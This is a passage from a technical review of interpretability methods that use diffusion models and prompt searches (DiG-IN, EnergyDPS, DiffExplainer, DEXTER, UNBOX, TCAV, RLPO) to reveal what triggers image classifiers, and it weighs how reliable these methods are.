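where w was 3 in these experiments. A decoder turns the final result into pixels.

In the version of the process used here, only the starting noise is random. The finished image is then a fixed function of z and the two sets of encodings, so gradient ascent can adjust all of them. DiG-IN also gives each step its own pair of encodings, unlike an ordinary prompt. These encodings are lists of numbers that needn't correspond to any wording, so the search can reach images that nobody could request in a sentence. DiffExplainer and DEXTER instead steer a diffusion model through its prompt.

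To compare two classifiers, for example, the search starts with random noise and the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name. It runs 25 denoising steps, decodes the image, cuts out 16 random crops, adds a little noise to each and passes them through the classifier. It averages the objective over the crops because the gradient from a single clean view is noisy and barely concentrated on the object. It sends the gradient back through all 25 steps, updates the starting noise and the encodings, and generates the image again. This cycle repeats 15 times. Keeping every intermediate result would exceed a graphics card's memory, so the program recomputes many of them as it sends the gradient back.

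The search needs access to the classifier's gradients, but the classifier doesn't have to be specially trained. The rest of the method depends on which objective the search maximises, and Augustin and colleagues use three.

### Images on which two classifiers disagree

For two classifiers f and g and a class y, the first objective is the difference in probability

p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)

so the search moves towards images that f assigns to the class and g does not. In the most revealing test, f was a zero-shot CLIP classifier, which compares images with class names and hadn't trained on ImageNet's labels. The classifier g was ConvNeXt-B, a 2022 design trained on ImageNet. Four class names gave clear errors, which the researchers checked against real pictures from LAION-5B, a vast collection of captioned web images.

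| CLIP's label | What the generated image shows | What real pictures showed |
|---|---|---|
| Steel arch bridge | A stone arch bridge | Many examples of the error |
| Wooden spoon | A spoon on a wooden table | Many examples of the error |
| Waffle iron | A waffle | The error again, though ConvNeXt also gave some waffles a high score |
| Space bar | The words "space bar" against outer space | The error again, but few pictures fitted the description |

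In each case, the image matches words in the class name without showing the object, probably because of how CLIP encodes compound names. Repeating the search with a different ImageNet classifier as g revealed the same errors, so they come from the CLIP model.

The bridge error appears in ImageNet too. The zero-shot classifier labels seven of the 50 validation photographs of viaducts (14%) "steel arch bridge". The generated image led directly to these seven, which a tester could in principle have found without it but could easily have missed in a list of wrong answers across 1,000 classes.

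Other pairs of networks differed in subtler ways. When f was an adversarially robust network and g was an ordinary one of the same design, the search kept each object's shape and removed its texture. The resulting images look like smooth cartoons, and the ordinary network gave them a probability of almost zero. ConvNeXt-B classified an empty wine glass as "goblet", while ViT-B classified it as "red wine". Both labels are wrong, since the glass isn't a goblet and contains no wine.

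The objective can miss triggers that both classifiers share. If both label an empty feeder "hummingbird" with equal confidence, the difference is zero, so the objective doesn't steer the search towards such images. Neuhaus and colleagues found that networks trained on the same images tend to share these triggers, so comparing two ImageNet classifiers is a poor way to find them. CLIP was a good choice because it had learned from different data in a different way.

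### Units, backgrounds and counterfactual images

The second objective is the activation of one unit in the last layer before the logits. A vision-language model lists the objects in the five training photographs that activate the unit most, Stable Diffusion draws each object eight times, and the search starts from the prompt with the highest average activation. In a ResNet-family ImageNet network, the method distinguished four units that all seemed to respond to water. Each responded strongly to its own kind of water and hardly at all to the images made for the other three. Images from the plain prompt "water" barely activated some of these units, while the optimised images activated them more strongly than any training photograph did.

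A variant starts from a real photograph and raises or lowers the unit's activation while keeping the object fixed. For a unit linked to "fiddler crab", raising the activation spread sand behind the crab and lowering it removed the sand. The crab hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in the class changed sharply. Augustin and colleagues then measured how much of the activation came from outside the object. The share was between 77% and 86% for four units that Salient ImageNet had labelled spurious, and between 31% and 50% for four labelled core. The method confines changes to the background, which inflates these shares for both groups, and the comparison covers only eight units.

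They also tested the harmful directions that Neuhaus and colleagues reported. Starting from pictures of a fireboat and an alligator, they increased only the contribution of one direction for "great white shark". The surface of the water changed and no part of a shark appeared, but the classifier labelled both images "great white shark" even though the boat and the alligator were still clearly visible. This comes closer to isolating the trigger than the earlier graffiti edits, which had also pushed directly towards the target class.

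The third objective makes a counterfactual image, which shows how a given photograph would have to change for the classifier to choose another class. For a photograph x₀ and a target class y, it is

log p(y | x) − (distance between x and x₀ outside the object)

The search first finds noise and encodings that reproduce the photograph. It replaces the name of the object in the prompt, keeps the overall layout, marks out the object with a segmentation model, and then optimises for 20 steps. The distance term ignores the object, so turning a red car blue adds no penalty, but changing the street behind it does.

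Thirty volunteers compared these images with those from DVCE, an earlier method. They judged 76.0% of DiG-IN's images realistic, against 40.4% of DVCE's. They preferred DiG-IN in 59.5% of comparisons and DVCE in 18.1%. The researchers excluded cases in which either method failed to reach 80% confidence in the target class, so these figures don't show how often the search succeeds.

Counterfactuals also helped explain the mislabelled viaducts. Turning a "steel arch bridge" into a "viaduct" mostly altered the shape of the arch, which suggests that CLIP was using the arch to tell the two apart. The same technique can show that an apparent error is not the classifier's fault. For EVA02-L, which scores 90.05% on ImageNet, most of the apparent errors that the researchers examined came from wrong labels or from photographs with several objects.

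DiG-IN inherits the diffusion model's weaknesses. Stable Diffusion doesn't associate the word "Clumber" with a breed of spaniel, and an attempt to turn a photograph into a Clumber spaniel first produced an image of a person, which the optimiser failed to correct. The method also requires far more computation than ordinary image generation.

### From one best image to a distribution

EnergyDPS, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, gives up looking for a single best image. Let p be the distribution of natural images. The method looks for a new distribution q that stays as close to p as possible, on the condition that the average activation of images drawn from q is at least some target m:

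minimise KL(q ‖ p) subject to (average of s over q) ≥ m

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from p and is zero when they are identical. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a higher target requires a larger β. Every natural image keeps some probability, and those with high activations gain the most.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit responds to moving water and that β makes each extra point of activation triple an image's weight:

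| Kind of image | Natural share | Activation | Weight multiplied by | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry land | 90% | 0 | 1 | 36% |
| Lake | 9% | 2 | 9 | 32% |
| Rapids | 1% | 4 | 81 | 32% |

Samples from the new distribution would show that the unit responds strongly to rapids and somewhat to lakes. Activation maximisation would return only rapids, or something more extreme than any real river.

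EnergyDPS draws such samples by steering a diffusion model as it removes noise. At every step, it predicts the finished image, calculates how to change that image to raise the activation, and nudges the current noisy image accordingly. EnergyDPS needs only one guided run per image, whereas DiG-IN repeats the entire process for each update.

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a vision model from 2025. DINOv3 doesn't choose from a list of labels, so the results concern its internal features, which a classifier built on top of it may or may not use. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to break the activations down into features that ideally respond to one thing each. They compared EnergyDPS with DiffExplainer and with MACO, a recent form of activation maximisation, on 100 randomly chosen features. Four people and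 two language models rated how clearly each set of four pictures showed a common theme, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made it.

| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.51 | 15.34 | 16.20 |
| Rating by people | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Rating by GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Rating by Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |
| Automatic quality score (QualiCLIP) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

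EnergyDPS gave clearer pictures at a similar level of activation. On NRQM, a second automatic score, it was almost equal to DiffExplainer (6.78 against 6.75).

In another experiment, the researchers steered samples towards both a DINOv3 feature and a fixed text prompt. As they strengthened the prompt's influence, the content of the pictures changed completely, but the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. A high activation therefore doesn't establish that the feature produced everything in the picture, or even its main subject.

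Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which stays close to natural images, may miss evidence that affects the model's output but doesn't look natural. A printed adversarial patch and the fooling images from 2014 would be examples.

Vis-Lens, which Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, describe, avoids optimising each picture. It first trains a small network on photographs whose effect on the target is known. The network arranges their codes so that images with strongly positive responses gather round one centre and those with strongly negative responses round another. An image with response r may lie at a typical distance of λ/|r| from its centre, so weak responses are left loosely placed. To make a new picture, the method moves a photograph's code part of the way towards a centre and passes the result to a diffusion model:

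new code = α × centre + (1 − α) × old code

Most of the tests concern the human brain, with responses predicted by another model. Vis-Lens reduced the predicted activity more than BrainACTIV, an earlier method, in all seven brain regions. It increased the predicted activity more than BrainACTIV in three regions, less in three and equally in one. The evidence on artificial networks is much more limited, and includes a unit that seems to respond to green plants with insects and another whose preference remained unclear. Lowering an activation could still help test classifiers, since some misses occur because a familiar background is absent. However, the landscape has to come from existing photographs, so a trigger that none of them contains won't affect it.

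### Whether the pictures can be trusted

These pictures are meant to help people predict how a network will respond to new images. Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this and found that natural example images helped people predict activations better than synthetic ones did. This weakens the case for optimising images, because finding the photographs in a dataset that most activate a unit is also much simpler.

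Geirhos and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic objection by showing that a network's builder can make its feature visualisations misleading. This is possible because an optimiser that starts from noise passes through images unlike any photograph. If the network responds to those images differently than to photographs, the visualisation shows only how it responds to the images in the search. An auditor who receives a model from someone with a reason to hide a trigger therefore can't rely on a feature visualisation alone.

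Nguyen and colleagues had already made a fair reply to the first criticism in their work on generators. Photographs are limited to what someone has photographed, and they don't show which part of the scene matters. If a unit responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, we can't tell whether the grass contributes. If an image built from scratch to activate the unit also contains grass, that is some evidence that it does. The argument is strongest when the pixels are optimised freely, since a generator trained on photographs may add grass simply because mowers usually stand on it. Raising and lowering the activation in one photograph, as DiG-IN does with the crab and the sand, is more informative because everything else stays nearly the same.

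More natural pictures partly address the second criticism too, since they are closer to the images the network will receive in use. But they can still mislead, and a realistic image of the wrong thing may be more convincing than an obviously artificial one. The ratings of EnergyDPS don't settle Borowski and colleagues' comparison, because the raters saw no dataset photographs and judged whether the pictures had a common theme, which is easier than predicting what else would activate the feature. A stricter test is to plant a known trigger in a network and see whether people can identify it from the pictures.

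The best available check for a trigger that nobody planted is to collect real photographs of the suspected feature, as Augustin and colleagues did with the bridges and spoons. This works least well for the rarest triggers, which are also the most likely to be missing from a test set. When they searched the billions of images in LAION-5B for a bar in outer space, they found only a few that fitted.

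## Optimising a text prompt until its images trigger the classifier

The searches described so far produce images, and a person still has to work out what the images have in common. Even DiG-IN, which adjusts a prompt's encodings, doesn't return a readable phrase. A search over the words themselves might produce "dogs and snow", which a person can read, question, or type into an image search engine to collect real photographs. The same prompt also gives a new image for each new starting noise, so the finding applies to a kind of image rather than a single picture. A search over words is less likely to find the faint static that fools a classifier, because no phrase can specify it pixel by pixel.

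The difficulty is that gradient ascent works by small steps, and there is no small step from "bee" to "flower".

### DiffExplainer and the missing bees

A text-to-image model turns each word of a prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) before doing anything else with it. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *DiffExplainer*, avoid the problem of discrete words by optimising such vectors directly. Their prompt can be as short as a start marker, one adjustable vector and an end marker. Write G(t, z) for the image that the generator makes from prompt vectors t and starting noise z. For a class c, the search looks for

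t* = the vectors t that minimise the average over z of −log p(c | G(t, z))

Each optimisation step draws new noise z. If z stayed the same, the vectors would adapt to that one noise pattern and stop working with any other. To reduce computation, the method uses a fast version of the diffusion model that needs fewer than ten denoising steps.

Pennisi and colleagues tried this on CaffeNet, an old relative of AlexNet that Nguyen and colleagues had studied. When they maximised the class "bee", the prompt vectors moved towards "flower", and the images showed flowers with no bee. For "dog sled" the images showed dogs, snow and trees, and for "flagpole" they showed the US flag. The 2016 generator of Nguyen and colleagues still produced bees for the class "bee". Pennisi and colleagues attributed this to its training, which limited it to images like those in its dataset.

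The drift to flowers is good evidence that flowers can trigger "bee" in CaffeNet, but not that the network responds more strongly to flowers than to bees, since the search follows whichever path raises the probability from where it started. Pennisi and colleagues also report that the outcome depends on the random seed and that some runs get stuck on unclear images.

Because the generated images are realistic, a program can check whether they show the object the class is named after. Pennisi and colleagues took the five most important units for each of 90 ImageNet classes in a robust ResNet-50 and optimised ten images per unit. A segmentation model then measured how much of each image the object filled. They counted a unit as spurious, rather than core, if the average share was low. For animals, the results agreed with Salient ImageNet's human labels more than 80% of the time when a class's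 five units were all core or all spurious. When a class had both kinds, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level. The researchers blame the human labels, which people based on heatmaps of individual photographs, but the automatic check could equally be at fault.

In a user study, 100 computer science students rated how closely generated images resembled the highlighted parts of real photographs, on a scale from 1 to 5. DiffExplainer's images averaged 3.08, compared with 2.40 for images from an older technique that edits pixels to strengthen a unit's activation.

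The optimised vectors still aren't words. In a short experiment at the end of the paper, the researchers forced a single vector to match an entry in the vocabulary. For the "bee" class in the robust ResNet-50, the search returned "a picture of flower cluster". DEXTER, from an overlapping team, builds its method on this idea.

### How DEXTER chooses its words

In DEXTER, Carnemolla and colleagues start from a sentence with up to six blanks, such as "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___". BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, proposes a word for each blank. It would otherwise favour the words most common in ordinary text, so DEXTER places an adjustable vector of 768 numbers, called the soft prompt, in front of the sentence. The search changes only this vector and keeps BERT, the image generator and the classifier fixed.

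For every blank, BERT scores each of the 30,522 entries in its vocabulary. Taking the highest-scoring word would stop gradients from passing back to the scores, because a tiny change in the scores usually leaves the chosen word the same. DEXTER instead uses Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to each score. It puts the word with the highest total in the image prompt, and uses the softmax of the totals to calculate gradients. The table shows an example with three words and invented numbers.

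| Word | BERT's score | Noise | Total | Used for the image | Used for the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 37% |
| snow | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1 | 55% |
| chair | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 8% |

The generator receives the plain word "snow", but the percentages change smoothly with BERT's scores, so the program can calculate how to adjust those scores. The noise also makes the search try different words. With these scores, "snow" would be chosen about 31% of the time even though "dog" scores higher.

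The chosen word then goes to Stable Diffusion, which reads prompts through CLIP's text encoder. CLIP's vocabulary of 49,408 entries only partly overlaps with BERT's, so DEXTER translates BERT words into CLIP words using a table of zeros and ones. Each BERT word that has a match in CLIP's vocabulary gets a row with a single 1, in the matching word's column. A word with no match gets a row of zeros, which gives the generator a meaningless input, so the search learns to avoid such words.

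Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates an image in four denoising steps, and the classifier scores it. For a class, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability of that class. For a unit inside the network, the loss is minus the unit's activation. The gradient passes back through the classifier, the generator, CLIP's text encoder, the translation table and BERT to the soft prompt, which is adjusted slightly before the next image is generated.

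*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025), which studies the generators themselves, describes another way to produce a readable prompt, using a method called PEZ. Before every run, PEZ substitutes the nearest vocabulary entry for each continuous vector. It calculates the gradient at those entries and updates the original continuous vectors with it. The paper uses the best entries found as the readable prompt.

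### Why the search needs a second loss

In early experiments, the gradient was so small by the time it reached the soft prompt that the search slowed down or never settled. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore added a term that involves only BERT. For each blank i, DEXTER remembers the word yᵢ that has worked best so far, and the full loss is

loss = (activation loss) − log s₁(y₁) − log s₂(y₂) − …

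where sᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability that BERT currently gives to the remembered word. If BERT gives it 2%, the term is 3.9, and if BERT gives it 50%, the term is 0.7. The gradient of this term doesn't have to pass through the classifier or the generator, so it gives the soft prompt a strong push towards words that have already produced high activations.

A word might produce one high activation by luck, so DEXTER averages the activation losses from every time it has tried a word and stores the word only if that average beats the current record. This helps with words the search has tried several times, but not with a lucky first try, when the average comes from a single image.

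The second loss makes a large difference. The scores below are the average number of images, out of 100, that the classifier assigned to the target class.

| | Activation loss only | With the second loss |
|---|---|---|
| One blank | 23.73 | 43.93 |
| Several blanks | 11.83 | 75.43 |

Without it, adding blanks made the results worse, probably because several words change at random in every round and a single activation can't show which of them helped. Enlarging the soft prompt from one vector to ten also lowered the score, from 87.75 to 44.50 in a test on eight classes.

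Rewarding words the search has already chosen could lock in an early mistake. To test this, the researchers started the search with a misleading remembered word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The average score was 76.8, about the same as the 75.4 from an ordinary start. In one ordinary run for "patio", the remembered word went from "head" and "book" through "tree" and "house" to "courtyard", "terrace" and finally "patio".

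### Thirty classes

The main comparison uses a robust ResNet-50 and 30 ImageNet classes. Salient ImageNet labels all five top units as spurious for 15 of these classes, including "snorkel" and "puck", and all five as core for the other 15, including "tiger" and "cello". For each class, Stable Diffusion made 100 images from each of four prompts. The table gives the average number of images that the classifier assigned to the class, followed by the standard deviation.

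| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.06 ± 38.86 | 86.40 ± 23.83 |
| ChatGPT's description | 41.20 ± 40.78 | 78.53 ± 34.02 |
| Caption from DiffExplainer | 33.20 ± 41.07 | 47.66 ± 44.80 |
| DEXTER | 63.00 ± 31.20 | 87.86 ± 15.14 |

DEXTER gains about 20 points over using the class name alone in the spurious classes and 1.5 in the core classes. This fits the idea behind the method. A picture of a tiger is already enough to trigger "tiger", so a better prompt adds little, but a classifier that relies on the surroundings responds more strongly when the prompt describes them.

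The standard deviations are large because scores vary widely between classes. With the bare name, "patio" scored 100 and "dog sled" 98, while "puck", "balance beam" and "howler monkey" scored 0. If we treat the two sets of 15 scores as independent, the standard error of the 20-point gain is about 13 points, so chance could account for it. Both prompts were tried on the same classes, so comparing them class by class would be a more sensitive test.

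A low score for the bare name can also have two causes. The classifier may predict a puck only when an image shows ice and players, as the ImageNet photographs suggest, or Stable Diffusion may be bad at drawing pucks. DEXTER's words could raise the score in either case. The search can also choose the name of the object, as it did with "patio". The score measures how well a prompt triggers a class, so someone still has to look at the words and images to decide whether the object is there.

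The class "dog sled" shows why this inspection is worthwhile. Carnemolla and colleagues ran the search, with one blank, on each of the network's five top units for the class. The resulting images and words matched the regions that the units respond to in real photographs, and none of the five results included a sled. A tester who only checked whether the classifier recognises dog sleds would miss this problem. The classifier almost always correctly labels images generated from the bare prompt "a picture of a dogsled", presumably because the generator also adds the dogs and the snow.

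To test whether the images also made sense to people, one hundred Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compared images from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with the highlighted regions of real photographs. They more often found a similarity in meaning or context for DEXTER's images, and in shape, colour or texture for DiffExplainer's. They chose "no similarity" less often for DEXTER. The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032).

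### From images to a written report

A single prompt may not cover everything that triggers a class, so DEXTER runs for up to 5,000 steps and saves 50 images that the classifier assigns to the target class. GPT-4o mini describes each image in a sentence, with instructions to include only what is visible and to mention ethnicity and age if the image shows a person. A second copy of GPT-4o mini receives the class name and the 50 captions, without the images, and writes a report on the attributes that seem to matter. Its instructions tell it to end with a verdict on whether the class is biased.

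Carnemolla and colleagues tested these reports on classifiers with a known bias. Using FairFaces, a set of face photographs balanced across seven demographic groups, they trained one ResNet-18 to tell people aged 20–29 from people aged 50–59 with equal numbers of men and women. They trained another with more men than women in the younger group and more women than men in the older one.

All four reports reached roughly the right conclusion. Those on the balanced classifier found no significant bias, although one flagged the older faces as looking too serious. Those on the biased classifier mentioned the excess of men among the young and of women among the old, but didn't make it prominent. The report on the younger group listed skin tone and idealised facial features first, and described the excess of men as a "slight focus". Nobody had planted a bias in skin tone. It might be a real property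 of the classifier, a tendency of Stable Diffusion, or something language models tend to mention when asked about bias in pictures of faces. An auditor who didn't already know which bias had been planted would have had trouble choosing among the claims.

The evaluation scores don't settle this, because the raters did know the answer. The Mechanical Turk workers were told whether the training set was biased, then rated how well each report identified this. Their average rating was 4.01 out of 5. GPT-4 rated all four reports higher than people did, by as much as 0.9 points on one report. The researchers also wrote reports from captions of the real training images. The average similarity in meaning between these and DEXTER's reports was 0.90, where 1 means identical. Some similarity is expected, because all of the reports follow the same template and discuss faces and ages. The similarity between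 reports on the biased and the balanced classifier would be a useful comparison.

Researchers can also use the reports to compare networks. DEXTER flagged "baseball player" as biased in all four ImageNet classifiers it examined, from AlexNet to a vision transformer, and "lion" in none. It flagged "jeep" in an ordinary ResNet-50 but not in the robust version. A fault that all four share probably comes from the training images, as probably do the triggers that Neuhaus and colleagues found in several networks.

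### Checking for invented explanations

A language model can write a plausible report about dog sleds without any evidence about the classifier. To check, the researchers extracted visual cues from the reports on the 30 ImageNet classes and added them to the bare prompts. For example, "a picture of a snorkel mask" became "a picture of a snorkel mask with young individuals and sharks". If the classifier does respond to the cues, more of the new images should trigger the class.

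The average rose from 64.73 to 81.06 images out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 7.4 to 25.2. Scores rose in 20 of the 21 classes that started below 100. "Snorkel" rose from 41 to 94, and "puck", with a cue about ice hockey, rose from 0 to 79. The one class in this group that fell was "rifle", which dropped from 85 to 68 when the prompt mentioned people in dark clothing, jackets and sunglasses. Carnemolla and colleagues count this as the one clear case of an invented explanation. Of the nine classes that started at 100, seven stayed there and two fell.

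Extra detail alone doesn't seem to raise the score, since ChatGPT's descriptions of the same classes did slightly worse than the bare names in the earlier comparison. A more serious problem is that the new prompts still name the object. The cue for "miniskirt" was "women wearing miniskirts", and it raised the score from 19 to 100, quite possibly because it made Stable Diffusion draw the skirt properly. The check therefore supports the claim that the cues matter, but it doesn't show whether a score rose because of a spurious feature or a better picture of the object. To separate the two, the prompt would have to describe only the cue, and someone would have to confirm that the object is missing from the images, as Neuhaus and colleagues did with their photographs of feeders.

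It also tests only statements that someone can turn into a picture. For example, it does not check the claim in one of the face reports that a classifier has absorbed social stereotypes about older people.

### Word searches without gradients

DEXTER takes about ten minutes per class on three H100 graphics cards, plus about 15 seconds for the images and the report, so all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take roughly a week. Having to pass gradients through the whole pipeline also limits the choice of generator. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) point out in *LINE* that methods of this kind mostly rely on old versions of Stable Diffusion, because every part must be differentiable and fit in memory.

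LINE replaces the gradient with a loop. A language model reads a list of concepts with their scores and proposes a new one, a newer generator draws five images of it, and the unit's average activation on those images becomes its score. The default is ten rounds, but in a longer test the results kept improving until about round 15. For one unit, the list began with "pool table" and "dumbbell" and the search arrived at "weightlifting". In tests on units of the robust ResNet-50, LINE's images activated the units more strongly than DEXTER's on average but often less strongly than DiffExplainer's. Zaigrajew and colleagues explain that gradient methods often exploit visual noise that no one can interpret, and that choosing real words, as DEXTER does, reduces this. More readable findings therefore seem to come with somewhat weaker activation. LINE can also miss concepts because its list starts with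 ImageNet class names. It failed on a unit linked to graduation clothes because none of the starting names helped.

UNBOX, the black-box method from DEXTER's team, uses fixed rules to turn each new class probability into a short instruction, for instance that the score has improved but is still very low. Two language-model agents then use this instruction to revise the prompt. With it, Carnemolla and colleagues found that water, waves and sea animals often trigger "snorkel" in a ResNet-50, and that scenes of typing trigger "space bar" in a vision transformer whether or not the key is visible.

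They also ran DEXTER again on the same 30 classes and compared the five best words from each method with the class name. On a scale where random words score 0.03, UNBOX scored 0.64 for the ResNet-50 and DEXTER 0.47. For the transformer, the scores were 0.49 and 0.34. As the researchers point out, similarity to the class name isn't a fair measure of a search for triggers. "Water" matches "snorkel" less closely than "mask" does, but it is a more useful discovery. UNBOX was also closer to captions of the training images, scoring 0.63 to DEXTER's 0.49 for the ResNet-50. Some of its advantage may come from a newer generator and a much larger language model. UNBOX is also slower, taking about 15 seconds per step on two H100s, so a difficult class that reaches the limit of 1,000 steps takes more than four hours.

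Searches over words can also miss triggers that are hard to name. UNBOX did badly on "howler monkey" because changing the wording hardly changed the probability. For that class, the classifier seems to respond to the texture of dense leaves. *ProDG* (2026), another method that optimises a generator's input to explain a fixed classifier, also depends on what its generator has learned to draw. For X-rays or satellite images, engineers would need a generator trained on such images, and few good ones may exist.

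## Training an image generator to produce influential concepts

Some visual properties are easier to show than to describe. Taparia and colleagues give the example of a dartboard pattern, which takes a whole sentence about alternating red and white circles to describe. A search over prompts can miss such properties, and UNBOX seems to have missed the dense leaves that raise the classifier's score for "howler monkey". Taparia and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning-based preference optimisation (RLPO), starts from ordinary words but trains the image generator during the search, so the same word produces different pictures at the end than at the beginning. The result is a set of images rather than a phrase. RLPO uses TCAV scores to decide which pictures are better.

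### Concept vectors and the TCAV score

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, or "testing with concept activation vectors", so that people could test any concept for which they had example images. To test stripes, someone collects photographs of striped things and some random photographs. A program runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing towards the striped side. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.

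The next step uses images of the class, in this case zebras. Write f(x) for the activations that image x produces at the chosen layer, and hₖ for the rest of the network, from that layer to the logit of class k. The sensitivity of the class to the concept, for that image, is

S(x) = (gradient of hₖ at f(x)) · v

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If S(x) is positive, moving the image's activations a little way towards the concept raises the logit. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this happens:

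TCAV score = (number of class-k images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class-k images)

In an invented example, the layer has only two units. One responds to stripes and the other to grass. The vector for "stripes" is (0.8, −0.6) because the striped photographs show less grass than the random ones. For one zebra photograph, the gradient is (2, 1), so the sensitivity is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. For another, the gradient is (0.5, 1), so the sensitivity is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The gradient differs between photographs because the later layers aren't linear. If the sensitivity is positive for 92 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.92.

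According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), a score near 1 means that the concept pushes images towards the class, a low score means that it pushes them away, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect. But any collection of images produces a vector, even if the images have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, against different random photographs, and keep the concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5.

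They also checked the score against a known answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption at the bottom, varying how often the caption was wrong. They then tested each network on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on the caption would do badly. All four relied more on the picture than on the caption for cabs, but for cucumbers, the more important cue varied by network. The TCAV scores closely matched both patterns. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, picked the more important cue only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

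The same method linked "red" to fire engines in GoogLeNet and Inception V3, as expected. It also linked "female" to aprons, an association an auditor would want to know about.

### The score counts signs and ignores size

A sensitivity of 0.001 counts for as much as a sensitivity of 10. The table compares two invented concepts, each tested on 100 images.

| Concept | Sensitivity on 92 images | Sensitivity on 8 images | TCAV score | Average sensitivity |
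|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.00 | −0.50 | 0.92 | +1.80 |
| B | +0.02 | −0.50 | 0.92 | −0.02 |

The two concepts have the same score, although B slightly lowers the logit on average. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that accounts for size, but they chose the count because it is easy to interpret.

Counting signs also makes the score unstable for concepts with little influence. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) explains that retraining the vector can flip the sign of a sensitivity close to zero. Collecting more concept images makes the vector more stable, but may not stabilize the count. The paper proposes a smooth replacement in which a sensitivity near zero counts as about half a vote. The score also depends on the layer. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports cases in a ResNet-50 where the scores for the same concept and class disagreed in direction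 between layers.

### How RLPO trains the generator

With TCAV alone, someone has to guess which concepts to test and then find pictures of them. RLPO automates both steps. It first builds a list of seed words by cutting photographs of the class into patches and giving them to BLIP, a model that answers questions about images. The seven questions cover the pattern, colours, background colour, background contents, primary texture, secondary texture and shape. RLPO then removes duplicates and near-synonyms from the answers, uses a vision-language model to score how well each remaining word matches the class's photographs, and keeps the top 20.

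An agent then picks one of the 20 words at each step. It learns by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from choosing word a in situation s. Here the situation is the set of pictures that the previous word produced. After each step, the agent adjusts its estimate:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [r + 0.99 × (best Q in the next situation) − Q(s, a)]

where r is the reward just received and α is a small step size. If the estimate for "stripes" is 2.0, the reward is 0.6, the best next estimate is 2.5 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is about 2.11. A neural network computes these estimates, since the situations are pictures and there are far too many to list.

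Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates ten images for the chosen word, and the program splits them at random into two groups of five. It trains a concept vector for each group and calculates a TCAV score for each vector. The agent's reward is the higher score multiplied by a factor that starts at 0.1 and rises towards 1 as training continues.

If neither score exceeds 0.7, RLPO also updates the generator. It treats the group with the higher score as the preferred one and applies direct preference optimisation, a technique that developers normally use to train models on people's choices between two outputs. The program adds noise to images from both groups and compares how accurately the generator estimates that noise before and after the update. In simplified form, the loss is

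loss = −log σ(−c [(change in error on preferred images) − (change in error on the other images)])

where σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), and c is a positive constant. With no change in either error, the loss is 0.69. If c is 20 and an update lowers the error on the preferred images by 0.03 while raising it on the others by 0.02, the loss falls to 0.31. The generator thus becomes better at drawing the kind of picture that scored higher and worse at drawing the other kind. RLPO trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone.

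In their conference slides, Taparia and colleagues illustrate the search for "zebra" with four words. Choosing "stripes" gives the agent a high reward, "mud" and "running" give moderate ones, and "square" gives none. The agent returns to the rewarded words, and by the sixth step "stripes" produces zebra stripes instead of arbitrary ones.

RLPO needs the classifier's activations and gradients to compute the scores. Unlike DEXTER, it doesn't pass gradients from the classifier back through the generator, which receives only the information about which group did better. This makes it easier to replace Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a newer model.

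### Where the search stops

The threshold of 0.7 keeps the generator from drifting until it produces pictures of the class itself. A picture of a zebra would probably score very well, but it poorly explains why a network labels an image "zebra". Taparia and colleagues show the drift with the seed word "zoo" and the class "tiger" in GoogLeNet. The first picture is an arbitrary zoo scene, which the classifier labels "oxcart". An animal appears by step 10, and it has more stripes by step 20 and a tiger's colours by step 30. The final picture is a tiger, which the classifier labels "tiger" with high confidence.

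Each stage might be a useful finding, since it suggests what the network responds to first. But the choice of stage depends on the threshold, and Taparia and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to set it for a particular level of abstraction.

Because the search stops as soon as a score passes 0.7, a concept can also pass by chance. Suppose a concept has no influence, but any group of five images has a 10% chance of passing by accident. After ten steps the search has scored 20 groups, and the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Repeating the training with different random photographs, as Kim and colleagues recommend, would catch many of these cases, but RLPO's published algorithm doesn't include this test.

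Groups of five images make the problem worse. At the layer used in GoogLeNet, each image produces 163,072 activations (832 channels on a 14 by 14 grid). With that many activations, a linear classifier can almost always separate five images from a modest number of random ones, whether or not the five have anything in common.

### Whether the agent earns its place

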